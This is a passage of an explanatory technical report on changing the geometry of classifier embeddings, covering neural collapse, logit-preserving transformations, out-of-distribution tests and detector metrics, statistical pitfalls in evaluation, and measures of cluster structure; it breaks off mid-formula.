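# Changing the geometry of learned embeddings without losing accuracy

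## Embeddings, class clusters and unfamiliar data

A neural network that classifies images, sentences or sounds turns each input into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and then computes the class from that list. Training tends to place the embeddings of one class near each other, so the classes form clusters. These clusters may be tight or loose, close together or far apart, long in some directions and flat in others. Researchers can change this geometry with an extra term in the training objective or a simple operation on the finished embeddings. They usually hope to keep the network's accuracy on familiar data and improve its performance on data unlike the training set. Whether they succeed depends a good deal on which of the four common tests of unfamiliar data they use, because the tests measure different abilities.

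### From image to prediction

A network with three classes (dog, cat and horse) receives a photograph of a dog as a grid of pixel values. A series of layers transforms this grid into a vector z, which has 512 entries in ResNet-18, a small and very common image network. In this report, "embedding" means this vector, the last one before the final layer, unless the text names another layer. Other names in the literature are "penultimate-layer activations", "last-layer features" and "representation".

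The final layer, or head, is linear. It has a matrix W with one row of weights per class, and a vector b with one constant per class. It uses the embedding z to compute Wz + b, which contains one score, called a logit, for each class. A class gets a high logit when the embedding points in roughly the direction of that class's row of weights. The network predicts the class with the highest logit.

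Training needs a finer measure than right or wrong. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. If the dog photograph gets logits of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for horse, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class, here about 0.41. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, call it the de facto loss for problems with several classes, and they split it into two parts:

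loss = −(logit of the correct class) + log(sum of the exponentiated logits)

The loss falls when the correct logit rises relative to the others. Doubling the three logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the answer as "dog" but lowers the loss to about 0.14. The loss can therefore keep falling long after the network classifies every training image correctly. As it does, the embeddings keep changing too, because training adjusts all the layers and not only the head.

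### Class means and spread

The class mean is the average of the training embeddings of one class, and the global mean is the average over all classes. Within-class spread is how far embeddings lie from their own class mean, and between-class spread is how far the class means lie from the global mean. For example, in one dimension, suppose one class has embeddings at 1 and 3 and another has embeddings at 7 and 9. The class means are 2 and 8, and the global mean is 5. The average squared distance is 1 from the embeddings to their class mean and 9 from the class means to the global mean. These add up to 10, the average squared distance from the embeddings to the global mean.

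In hundreds of dimensions, spread has directions as well as a size, so covariance matrices replace these single numbers. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write the same identity as Σ_T = Σ_B + Σ_W, which means that total covariance equals between-class plus within-class covariance when the classes are of equal size. Class separation compares the two parts and can be measured numerically in several ways. Some of the within-class spread is nuisance variation, which has no bearing on the label, such as blur in a photograph or the strength of the stain on a microscope slide.

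Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, measure geometry at the layer just before the head because the final decision is a linear readout from that layer. However, the readout does not fix the geometry, since stretching or rotating the embeddings and making the inverse change in the head leaves every logit unchanged.

### Changing the geometry

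A regulariser is a term that the designer adds to the training loss to favour some property of the result. Centre loss is a plain example. It came out of face recognition in 2016, as *Center Loss Regularization for Continual Learning* (2021) recounts, and it penalises the squared distance between each embedding and the centre of its class:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ · ½ Σ ‖z_i − c_i‖²

Here z_i is the embedding of example i, and c_i is the centre of its class, which training recomputes at each iteration by averaging. λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to cross-entropy. An embedding two units from its centre adds 2λ to the loss and one four units away adds 8λ, so the penalty pulls hardest on the embeddings farthest from their centres. Cross-entropy meanwhile keeps the classes apart. The distinction between a loss and a regulariser is partly a matter of convention. Kornblith and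 colleagues do not distinguish firmly between them, since many regularisers are just additional terms in the same sum.

A post-hoc transformation changes embeddings after training, without changing the layers that produce them. *SimpleShot* (2019), a paper on classifying from a handful of labelled examples, uses two simple ones. It subtracts the mean embedding from every embedding (centring), then scales each result to length 1. Centring alone doesn't change the distances between embeddings, but it changes the effect of the scaling. Suppose the mean is (10, 0) and two embeddings lie at (10, 1) and (10, −1), a distance of 2 apart. Centring moves them to (0, 1) and (0, −1), which already have length 1, so scaling leaves them 2 apart. Without centring, scaling would leave them only about 0.2 apart, because their large shared component makes each about 10 long.

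Both examples are lightweight, meaning they need little added computation or data. Centring takes one average and a subtraction. Centre loss takes one squared distance per training example. *Learning Discriminative features using Center Loss and Reconstruction as Regularizer* (2019), on recognising emotion in speech, uses it instead of contrastive and triplet losses, which compare training examples with one another, because it has less overhead. A larger network or a new collection of images might well help more, but would need more computation or data.

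A method is targeted when it aims at a geometric property that can be named beforehand, such as the distance of embeddings from their class centre. Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, use the word for penalties of this kind. They want such penalties because if a penalty changes one known property, a change in the network's behaviour is easier to trace back to that property. Weight decay, the common penalty on the squared size of the network's weights, is lightweight but not targeted. It adds almost no computation and affects the geometry, but Kirti and Zylberberg note that it appears to act through several mechanisms at once.

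### Neural collapse

Even without a geometric penalty, training pushes embeddings towards a particular arrangement, a tendency Papyan and colleagues named neural collapse. They studied the "terminal phase" of training, which begins when the network first classifies essentially every training example correctly and continues while the loss shrinks towards zero. They describe four connected changes, NC1 to NC4.

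In NC1, or variability collapse, the spread within each class shrinks towards zero, so the embeddings of all training images of dogs end up at practically the same point.

NC2 describes how the class means are arranged. After the global mean is subtracted, they approach equal length, and the angle between every pair approaches the same value, the widest that all pairs can share. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. With three classes, it consists of three arrows of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with their tips at the corners of an equilateral triangle. The cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2. For C classes the cosine is −1/(C − 1), the lowest value that all pairs can share. If C vectors of length 1 have pairwise cosines all equal to c, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)c. A squared length is never negative, so c must be at least −1/(C − 1), and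 it equals that value exactly when the vectors sum to zero. Two classes therefore point in opposite directions, and four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With 1,000 classes the cosine is about −0.001, so the angle is nearly a right angle.

NC3 is the alignment of the head with the embeddings. Each class's row of weights comes to equal that class's mean multiplied by a positive constant, which is the same for all classes.

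NC4 means that the network's decision simplifies to choosing the class with the nearest mean. When collapse is complete, this follows from the other properties. The squared distance from an embedding z to a class mean m, with both measured from the global mean, is ‖z‖² − 2⟨z, m⟩ + ‖m‖², where ⟨z, m⟩ is the inner product. The first term is the same for every class, and by NC2 so is the last. The nearest mean therefore has the largest inner product with z, and by NC3 its class also has the largest logit, provided the constants in b favour no class.

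Full collapse is a limit that real networks approach to varying degrees, and there is now some theory about why they approach it. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, prove that when ResNets and transformers have a penalty on the weights and equal numbers of examples per class, the solutions with the lowest loss are approximately collapsed, and they get closer to full collapse as depth grows. The theorem doesn't show that a given training run reaches those solutions.

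NC1 to NC4 also describe only the training data. Images outside the training set may scatter widely around the point where the training images of their class converge, so *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) treats collapse on the training set and collapse on test data as separate questions.

### Four tests of unfamiliar data

Held-out accuracy, the usual measure of performance, is accuracy on unseen examples from the same distribution as the training data. Data from a different distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). Because OOD data can differ from the training data in many ways, a claim that a method "helps on OOD data" means little without details of the test.

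Shifted-input accuracy measures how well a network classifies altered or unfamiliar images of its original classes, such as a dog in fog or photographs from a new kind of camera. The network, including its head, is left unchanged. The best-known benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They made it from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each. They forbid training on ImageNet-C, so the corruptions should be new to the network.

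Transfer accuracy measures how well a network's embeddings work for classes it was not trained on. The experimenter discards the head, freezes the rest of the network, computes embeddings for images of the new classes and trains a new classifier on them. A linear classifier used this way is called a linear probe. Chou and colleagues train networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and probe them on the classes of CIFAR-100, which do not overlap with those ten. The probe is trained on labelled examples of the new classes, so the test measures whether the old embeddings still contain the information needed to tell those classes apart. A network whose embeddings lack any information irrelevant to its original ten classes might do badly on this test and very well on held-out data.

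OOD detection means deciding whether an image belongs to any of the known classes, without naming a new one. A detector computes a score for the image and compares it with a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest score, the largest softmax probability, which was 0.67 for the dog photograph above. Other scores use the logits or the embedding directly. The difficulty depends heavily on what the unfamiliar images are. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a standard benchmark, distinguish near-OOD from far-OOD data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, other small photographs of objects are near-OOD and handwritten digits are far-OOD. Under their definition, a blurry photograph of a dog still belongs to a known class, so an ideal detector accepts it.

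Worst-group accuracy measures how well a network handles subgroups within familiar classes. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of waterbirds and landbirds on backgrounds of water or land. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any of them. Most waterbirds in the training set appear on water, so a network can classify many images correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In a test set with the same proportions, a classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong and everything else right would have an average accuracy of 98.8% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. The combination of waterbird and land is rare in training but not strictly new to the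 network.

Papers on this subject use the same terms in different ways. Zhang and colleagues use "OOD generalisation" to mean performance on corrupted or otherwise altered images of the original classes. Chou and colleagues use it to mean performance on classes that the network never trained on, as do Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*. Harun and colleagues point out that this differs from earlier usage. Descriptions of "OOD detection" also differ. Chou and colleagues describe detection methods as typically working with shifts that leave the set of labels unchanged, whereas Zhang and colleagues define the task by labels outside that set.

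### Scoring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of detection because it depends on the chosen threshold and on how common foreign images are. AUROC and FPR95 are standard alternatives. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen foreign one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. FPR95 is the share of foreign inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so lower values are better.

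Suppose a detector scores 20 familiar and 5 foreign images, and a high score means "familiar". Twelve familiar images score 0.9, seven score 0.7 and one scores 0.4. The foreign images score 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Twelve familiar images score higher than the foreign image at 0.8, 19 score higher than each of those at 0.6 and 0.5, and all 20 score higher than each of the last two. The familiar image therefore scores higher in 90 of the 100 possible pairs of one familiar and one foreign image, which gives an AUROC of 90%. Accepting 95% of the familiar images, or 19 out of 20, requires a threshold of 0.7. That threshold also accepts one of the five foreign images, so FPR95 is 20%.

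This calculation treats familiar data as the positive class, as do *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), *OpenOOD* (2022), which is the first version of the benchmark, and Harun and colleagues. In version 1.5, Zhang and colleagues count foreign data as positive instead. The detector must then catch 95% of the foreign images. Since there are only five, it must catch them all, including the one that scores 0.8. Eight familiar images score below 0.8, so the detector wrongly flags them as foreign too, and FPR95 for the same scores becomes 40%. AUROC is 90% under either convention.

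## Why equal accuracy leaves the geometry open

Two networks can give the same answer for every possible image and still arrange their embeddings very differently. Some changes to the geometry therefore don't reduce accuracy. Those changes also can't improve accuracy on shifted inputs, because the network's answers stay the same on unfamiliar images too.

### Changing the embedding and the head together

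Take any invertible matrix A, such as a rotation or a stretch. Replace every embedding z by Az and the head's weights W by WA⁻¹. The logits become

(WA⁻¹)(Az) + b = Wz + b

because A⁻¹ and A cancel. The calculation makes no assumption about the image, so it holds for every input, familiar or not.

In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) changed the embedding geometry of a small convolutional network with 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Every prediction stayed the same, and the logits moved by about 0.00001, which is rounding error. The cosine similarity between two embeddings (the cosine of the angle between them) changed by 0.05 on average. The lists of each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had a mean overlap of 0.72, measured as the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct images across both lists. For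 almost the same overlap in an experiment on handwritten digits, Cain says that 28% of neighbours changed. This is an overstatement, because two lists of ten with this overlap share between eight and nine images, so about one neighbour in six changed.

Conversely, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves that if two networks assign the same probabilities to every input, an invertible matrix maps one network's embeddings to the other's, provided that the embeddings and the head's weights vary enough to cover all directions. Networks whose probabilities are only close can differ by more. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two such networks whose embeddings are not related by any continuous map, and therefore not by any matrix. Equal accuracy is a much weaker condition than equal or close probabilities, since two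 equally accurate networks can make their mistakes on different images.

### Directions that do not affect the logits

With 10 classes and 512 entries in the embedding, the null space of W, which contains every vector n for which Wn = 0, has at least 502 dimensions. With the head fixed, adding any such n to an embedding z leaves the logits unchanged, because W(z + n) = Wz. The added vector can differ from image to image. A transformation can also delete the null-space part of every embedding without changing held-out accuracy, but deletion is not invertible, and a linear probe for new classes might then lack information it needs.

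The size of the null space depends on the number of classes. ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet has 1,000 classes and only 512 entries in its embedding, so there may be no direction that leaves the logits unchanged.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, examine experiments that overwrite a network's internal activations to find out what they encode. They count changes within the null space of the following layers as harmless if only the output matters, but warn that it is hard to identify all such directions in practice, because a change can have effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. This is a problem for changes made deep inside a network, but not for changes to the last embedding, where we can compute the null space from W.

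A two-dimensional example shows how much the geometry can change. Suppose two equally common Gaussian classes have means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and each has a standard deviation of 0.5 along the first coordinate and 2 along the second. The head predicts the class from the sign of the first coordinate. Its accuracy is 97.7%, because each mean lies two standard deviations from the boundary.

Multiplying the second coordinate by 0.1 reduces total within-class variance from 0.25 + 4 = 4.25 to 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29. Between-class variance remains 1, so its ratio to within-class variance rises from about 0.24 to 3.4. On a plot, two long, overlapping groups of points become two distinct clusters. The head's predictions are exactly the same.

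### Which tests can respond

A compensated change doesn't affect shifted-input accuracy or worst-group accuracy, since both depend on the network's predictions. It also doesn't affect OOD detection that uses the largest softmax probability as its score, because that score depends only on the logits.

A method that uses distances or angles between embeddings may behave differently. In the example above, suppose a new positive image has its embedding at (0.8, 0), and a nearest-neighbour classifier has two labelled embeddings, a positive one at (1, 3) and a negative one at (−1, 0). The new embedding is 3.0 from the positive one and 1.8 from the negative one, so the classifier mislabels the image, although the head labels it correctly. After the second coordinate shrinks, the positive one is at (1, 0.3), 0.36 from the new embedding, and both the classifier and the head label the image correctly.

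*Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the lowest loss a linear probe can reach on any new data is the same under any invertible transformation. This no longer holds when the probe has a penalty on its squared weights. If a coordinate shrinks to a tenth of its size, the probe needs a weight ten times as large to use it, and the penalty on that weight is a hundred times as large. The probe will therefore tend to rely less on that coordinate, which helps if the coordinate contains noise and hurts if the new classes differ along it.

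Researchers disagree somewhat about how seriously to take the original distances. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analysed linear models with exact solutions. They found that cosine similarities are not unique in some of these models, while in others the choice of regularisation implicitly determines them. Cain concludes that researchers should either use quantities that no invertible transformation can alter or fix the coordinates explicitly, for instance by whitening. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue against using such invariant quantities to compare networks. They prove that when embeddings have at least as many entries as there are examples, any measure with that invariance gives the same score to every full-rank set of embeddings. They point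 out that networks trained from different random starts develop similar large directions of variation, and that gradient descent learns faster along such directions. Training therefore shapes the distances, even though the predictions do not determine them.

The same freedom makes a geometric penalty harder to interpret. Halving every embedding and doubling the head's weights cuts the centre loss to a quarter but leaves every logit unchanged. Weight decay on the head discourages this rescaling, but a lower penalty still doesn't prove that the network computes a different function from image to class. Accuracy on shifted inputs can improve only if that function changes, because the network must predict differently on at least some of those inputs.

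Even when an embedding contains the right information, the model may not use it. *The Objective Decides* (2026) reports on twelve models trained on a task with a misleading shortcut. A simple readout recovered the task-relevant quantity perfectly from all twelve, but six still relied on the shortcut. Those six had an OOD accuracy of 0.14, against 1.00 for the models that used the quantity in their predictions. Transforming the embeddings and adjusting the head to compensate would not have changed either accuracy.

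### Preservation by construction and by measurement

A compensated change preserves accuracy by construction. The proof covers every input, so a test set is useful only for catching programming and rounding errors. Classification accuracy is also guaranteed to stay the same when a system classifies with its original embeddings and sends altered ones to a separate detector.

If the constants in b are zero, scaling an embedding to length 1 changes the softmax probabilities but not the predicted class, because it divides all the logits by the same positive number, the embedding's original length.

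A regulariser does not guarantee that accuracy is preserved, because it changes the whole course of training. The experimenter therefore has to measure accuracy, and a non-inferiority test is a good way to judge the result. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest acceptable drop in accuracy, and then checks whether the data rule out a larger drop.

Suppose the old and new networks classify the same 10,000 images. The new one gets 120 images wrong that the old one got right, and 100 right that the old one got wrong. The change in accuracy is (100 − 120)/10,000, or −0.2 percentage points. Only the images on which the networks differ contribute to the uncertainty, and the standard error is

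√(120 + 100 − (120 − 100)²/10,000) / 10,000 ≈ 0.0015

or about 0.15 points. The one-sided 95% bound is −0.2 − 1.645 × 0.148, which is about −0.44 points. The new network passes with a margin of 0.5 points and would fail with a margin of 0.3. The experimenter must therefore fix the margin before seeing the result.

A conventional significance test checks whether the change in accuracy is distinguishable from zero, not how large a loss remains plausible. Here the change is about 1.35 standard errors from zero, so it would count as "not significant", and a careless report might say that accuracy was preserved. With only 1,000 images and the same proportions (12 newly wrong, 10 newly right), the difference would be even less significant, yet the bound would fall to about −0.97 points. A non-significant result on a small test set is therefore weak evidence that accuracy was preserved.

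### Losses that an average can hide

On 220 images in this example, one network is right and the other is wrong, but their total error counts differ by only 20. If those 20 extra errors all fell in one of 100 equally large classes, per-class accuracy would show a 20-point drop for that class.

Calibration can also change. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) tested networks on new subtypes of known categories, comparable to a dog breed missing from the training set. Accuracy fell but confidence hardly did. When image corruption caused the same loss of accuracy, confidence dropped much further. Recalibration on familiar subtypes narrowed the gap but did not close it. A method could therefore pass a non-inferiority test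 on accuracy and still make a network's errors on new subtypes harder to notice.

The test above also compares only two trained networks. It doesn't measure how the results would change if the experimenter retrained both with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and the order of the training examples. On unfamiliar data, results can vary a lot between seeds.

### Underspecification

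D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors with similar held-out performance. One of their examples is a simulated epidemic in which infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long a person stays infectious. The growth rate is the same for β = 0.5 per day and D = 4 days as for β = 0.35 per day and D = 10 days. Models with the same early growth rate but different values of β and D fit the early data equally well, but their forecasts of the peak can differ by orders of magnitude.

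The image experiment used 50 copies of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, that differed only in the random seed. Each copy was tested on ImageNet-C at the highest severity and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test set | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (held-out) | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
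| Contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The spread in accuracy across copies is more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, but only about twice as large on ObjectNet. Among these copies, held-out accuracy was a poor predictor of accuracy on corrupted images. A larger network pretrained on more data had the same problem, with a standard deviation across copies of 0.1 points on ImageNet and 1.9 points on images with corrupted contrast. Two classifiers of eye disease that differed only in their random seed had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types used in training but clearly different calibration on a fifth.

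A paper on embedding geometry should at least show that its gains are larger than these figures would produce by chance. Suppose a new penalty has no effect, and a researcher trains one network with it and one without. The difference in their accuracy on pixelated images would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points (2.4 × √2), so a gain of three points would not be unusual. Averaging over five seeds on each side would reduce the standard deviation to about 1.5 points.

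Underspecification is also a reason to expect that a well-chosen penalty could work. D'Amour and colleagues contrast it with structural failure, in which the best predictor for the training distribution has to use a misleading cue. Surgical ink around skin lesions is one such cue, because doctors mark the lesions they consider cancerous and may know things that the photograph does not show. Removing such a cue lowers held-out accuracy. In an underspecified problem, some equally accurate predictors do not use the cue. The difficulty is to steer training towards one of them, which D'Amour and colleagues suggest need not reduce held-out performance.

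More recent work supports the basic observation. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) trained 50 medical-imaging models for each combination of dataset and architecture, varying only the initial weights of the last layer, and treated them as equally plausible solutions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared 100 models for each source of randomness. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), the models had very similar accuracies whichever source varied. Chou and colleagues also found networks with nearly identical held-out accuracy but markedly different transfer accuracy.

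### Tuning on the unfamiliar data

Most geometric methods have at least one setting to choose, such as the weight λ of a penalty. If a researcher tries several values and keeps the one with the best OOD test result, the reported gain will be too high. Suppose ten values of λ are equally useless and each trained network varies by the 2.4 points found for pixelation. The best of the ten will beat their average by about 3.7 points through luck alone. The test data are also no longer truly unfamiliar, because the researcher used them to choose λ. The researcher can avoid both problems by choosing λ on held-out familiar data, or on a kind of shift that the final test does not include.

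*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compares nine algorithms on seven datasets, using three rules for choosing a method's settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a method incomplete without such a rule. When done carefully, ordinary training matched or beat the specialised methods across the datasets, so at least part of the apparent progress in earlier papers may have come from uneven tuning and weak baselines.

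### Accuracy on the line

Even a real gain on shifted inputs may simply reflect higher held-out accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its held-out accuracy. For many kinds of shift, the points fell close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, a new collection of photographs in the same ten classes, the line explained 99.7% of the variance. It explained 99.0% for CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing the regularisation, the length of training or the number of training examples moved models along the line.

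A gain in accuracy on shifted data should therefore be compared with the usual trend line. Suppose the trend pairs 90% held-out accuracy with 80% on the shifted data, and 92% with 83%. If a penalty moves a network from the first pair to the second, it has made the network a better classifier in general, and any other method that raised held-out accuracy by two points would have done the same. If it instead raises accuracy on the shifted data to 83% while held-out accuracy stays at 90%, it has specifically improved robustness, by three points above the trend.

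Miller and colleagues plot accuracies on a probit scale, which converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations that would produce it under a Gaussian curve. An accuracy of 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. They explain the line with a simple model in which two classes have means μ and −μ and the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has a probit accuracy of θ·μ/(σ‖θ‖). Suppose the shift changes μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and changes σ to γσ. The new probit accuracy is

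(α/γ) × (old probit accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ/‖θ‖)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed θ, so the last term is close to zero. This leaves a line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier.

The derivation also implies that the line should fail in some cases, such as when a shift changes the shape of the data's spread as well as its size. A classifier that relies on directions with little spread does well on familiar data, but noise of equal strength in all directions does the most damage in those directions. Miller and colleagues found that a penalty on squared weights improves robustness in that setting, so a regulariser can lift a network above the line for at least some shifts. Their CIFAR-10 experiments were consistent with the theory. The line explained 93% of the variance when the added noise had the same covariance as the images,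 but only 44% when the noise was equal in all directions.

The trend was weakest for Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides in which the OOD images come from a new hospital with different staining. Models with 95% held-out accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's slides. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. On such data, unlike on CIFAR-10.2, a change in geometry could raise or lower OOD accuracy a lot without changing held-out accuracy.

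Later papers have narrowed the claim, mostly by studying misleading cues. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found a moon-shaped relation instead of a line when such cues were present. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examined coloured digits whose colour usually indicated the label. When some training labels were also wrong and the networks fitted them exactly, higher held-out accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Stopping training early restored the usual trend.

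Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for the same reversal inside standard benchmarks. Across 1,800 models that classified chest X-rays, the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy at an unseen hospital system was 0.86. They then searched that system's 71,433 X-rays for a subset with the lowest possible correlation, and found one of 55,000 images where the correlation was −0.60. Because a search like this could find such a subset by chance, they evaluated the chosen subsets on models left out of the search. Random subsets kept the positive trend. The size of the effect varied a lot between benchmarks. In PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a reversed trend made up only 6% of the out-of-distribution images.

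On most standard benchmarks, taken as a whole, out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy still rises in line with in-distribution accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that this pattern makes the benchmarks unsuitable for testing whether a method reduces reliance on misleading cues, because their shifts do not penalise that reliance. Worst-group accuracy may also need a separate baseline. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied data from several sources in which the mix of labels within each source changes after training. Held-out worst-group accuracy predicted OOD worst-group accuracy poorly, while the size of the shift predicted it well. For this kind of data, a fair comparison tests the old and new networks at several sizes of shift.

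## Measuring cluster structure and what it predicts

Researchers summarise the arrangement of classes in an embedding with a few numbers. Some measure cluster size relative to the gaps between clusters, and others describe the shape of each cluster. Several of these numbers correlate with performance on unfamiliar data, but the strength and even the direction of the correlation depend on the test and the networks being compared.

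### Cluster size

NC1, the label for variability collapse, is also the name of a measure of it. Chou and colleagues compute it as

NC1 = (1/C) · tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here C is the number of classes, Σ_W and Σ_B are the within-class and between-class covariance matrices, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts Σ_B only along directions in which the class means differ appreciably. A smaller NC1 means tighter classes. The earlier one-dimensional example has two classes, a within-class variance of 1 and a between-class variance of 9, so its NC1 is ½ × 1/9, or about 0.06.

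Because of the pseudo-inverse, NC1 ignores spread in directions that don't separate the class means. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes, the means differ only along the first coordinate, where each class has a variance of 0.25, so NC1 is ½ × 0.25/1 = 0.125. Shrinking the second coordinate greatly raised the ratio of between-class to total within-class variance but didn't change NC1. So two papers could both report within-class spread relative to between-class spread and reach different conclusions about whether the clusters became tighter.

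Kornblith and colleagues use directions instead of variances. Their class-separation index is

R² = 1 − (mean cosine distance within classes) / (mean cosine distance over all pairs)

where the cosine distance is one minus the cosine similarity. Suppose one class has embeddings at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and another has the negatives of these. Counting each embedding's zero distance to itself, as the formula does, the mean distance is 0.2 within classes and 1.0 over all pairs, so R² is 0.8. A value of 1 means that all embeddings of a class point the same way. A value of 0 means that two embeddings of the same class are no closer in direction than two embeddings picked at random. On ImageNet, R² ranged from 0.35 to 0.85 depending on the training loss, and losses with a higher R² generally gave embeddings that transferred worse.

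### Cluster shape

The participation ratio estimates how many directions a class varies in. It uses the eigenvalues λ of the class's covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal directions:

participation ratio = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

Three equal eigenvalues give a participation ratio of 3. Eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction dominates. Dividing all three by 100 gives the same ratio, so a cluster can shrink enough for NC1 to fall a hundredfold while its participation ratio stays the same. Numerical rank is a cruder measure that counts the directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest. It is 3 for both sets of eigenvalues.

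Unlike either count, the measures of the GLUE framework (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency) reflect whether the variation makes the classes harder to tell apart. They build on *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017), which defined a radius and a dimension for each class's cloud of responses. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) explains that those two quantities captured only the geometry within classes, and that GLUE added measures of how different classes' centres and directions of variation line up.

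GLUE starts with a thought experiment. Take the embeddings of two classes and fill in each cloud to make a solid convex shape. Project both shapes onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions and check whether a linear classifier can still separate them. The critical number of neurons, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions at which it can do so with a probability of at least one half. Well-separated classes survive projection to very few dimensions, so they have a low N_crit. Chou and colleagues give the formula

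N_crit = P · D_eff / [Ψ_eff · (1 + 1/R_eff²)]

where P is the number of classes under comparison. The other three quantities come from anchor points, the points in each shape that matter most for separating the classes under a given random projection. They play a role similar to that of the support vectors in a support vector machine. The average of a class's anchor points is its centre. The effective dimension, D_eff, is roughly the number of directions in which the anchor points vary around the centre, and the effective radius, R_eff, is roughly the size of that variation relative to the length of the centre vector.

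Effective utility, Ψ_eff, is the share of N_crit that comes from variation within the classes, and it lies between 0 and 1. If every class shrinks to a point, utility falls to zero because no such variation remains, although the classifier still needs some dimensions to tell the points apart.

Suppose two classes have D_eff = 10, R_eff = 1 and Ψ_eff = 0.9. Then N_crit is 20/(0.9 × 2), or about 11. With the other values fixed, halving the dimension reduces N_crit to 5.6, halving the radius reduces it to 4.4, and lowering the utility to 0.6 raises it to about 17.

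### Predicting accuracy on a shifted test set

An earlier attempt to predict accuracy from cluster structure kept the network fixed and varied the test set. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, wanted to estimate a network's accuracy on shifted images without having their labels. They grouped the embeddings of the shifted images by the network's own predictions and computed a dispersion score:

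S = log[ Σ m_j ‖μ_j − μ‖² / (k − 1) ]

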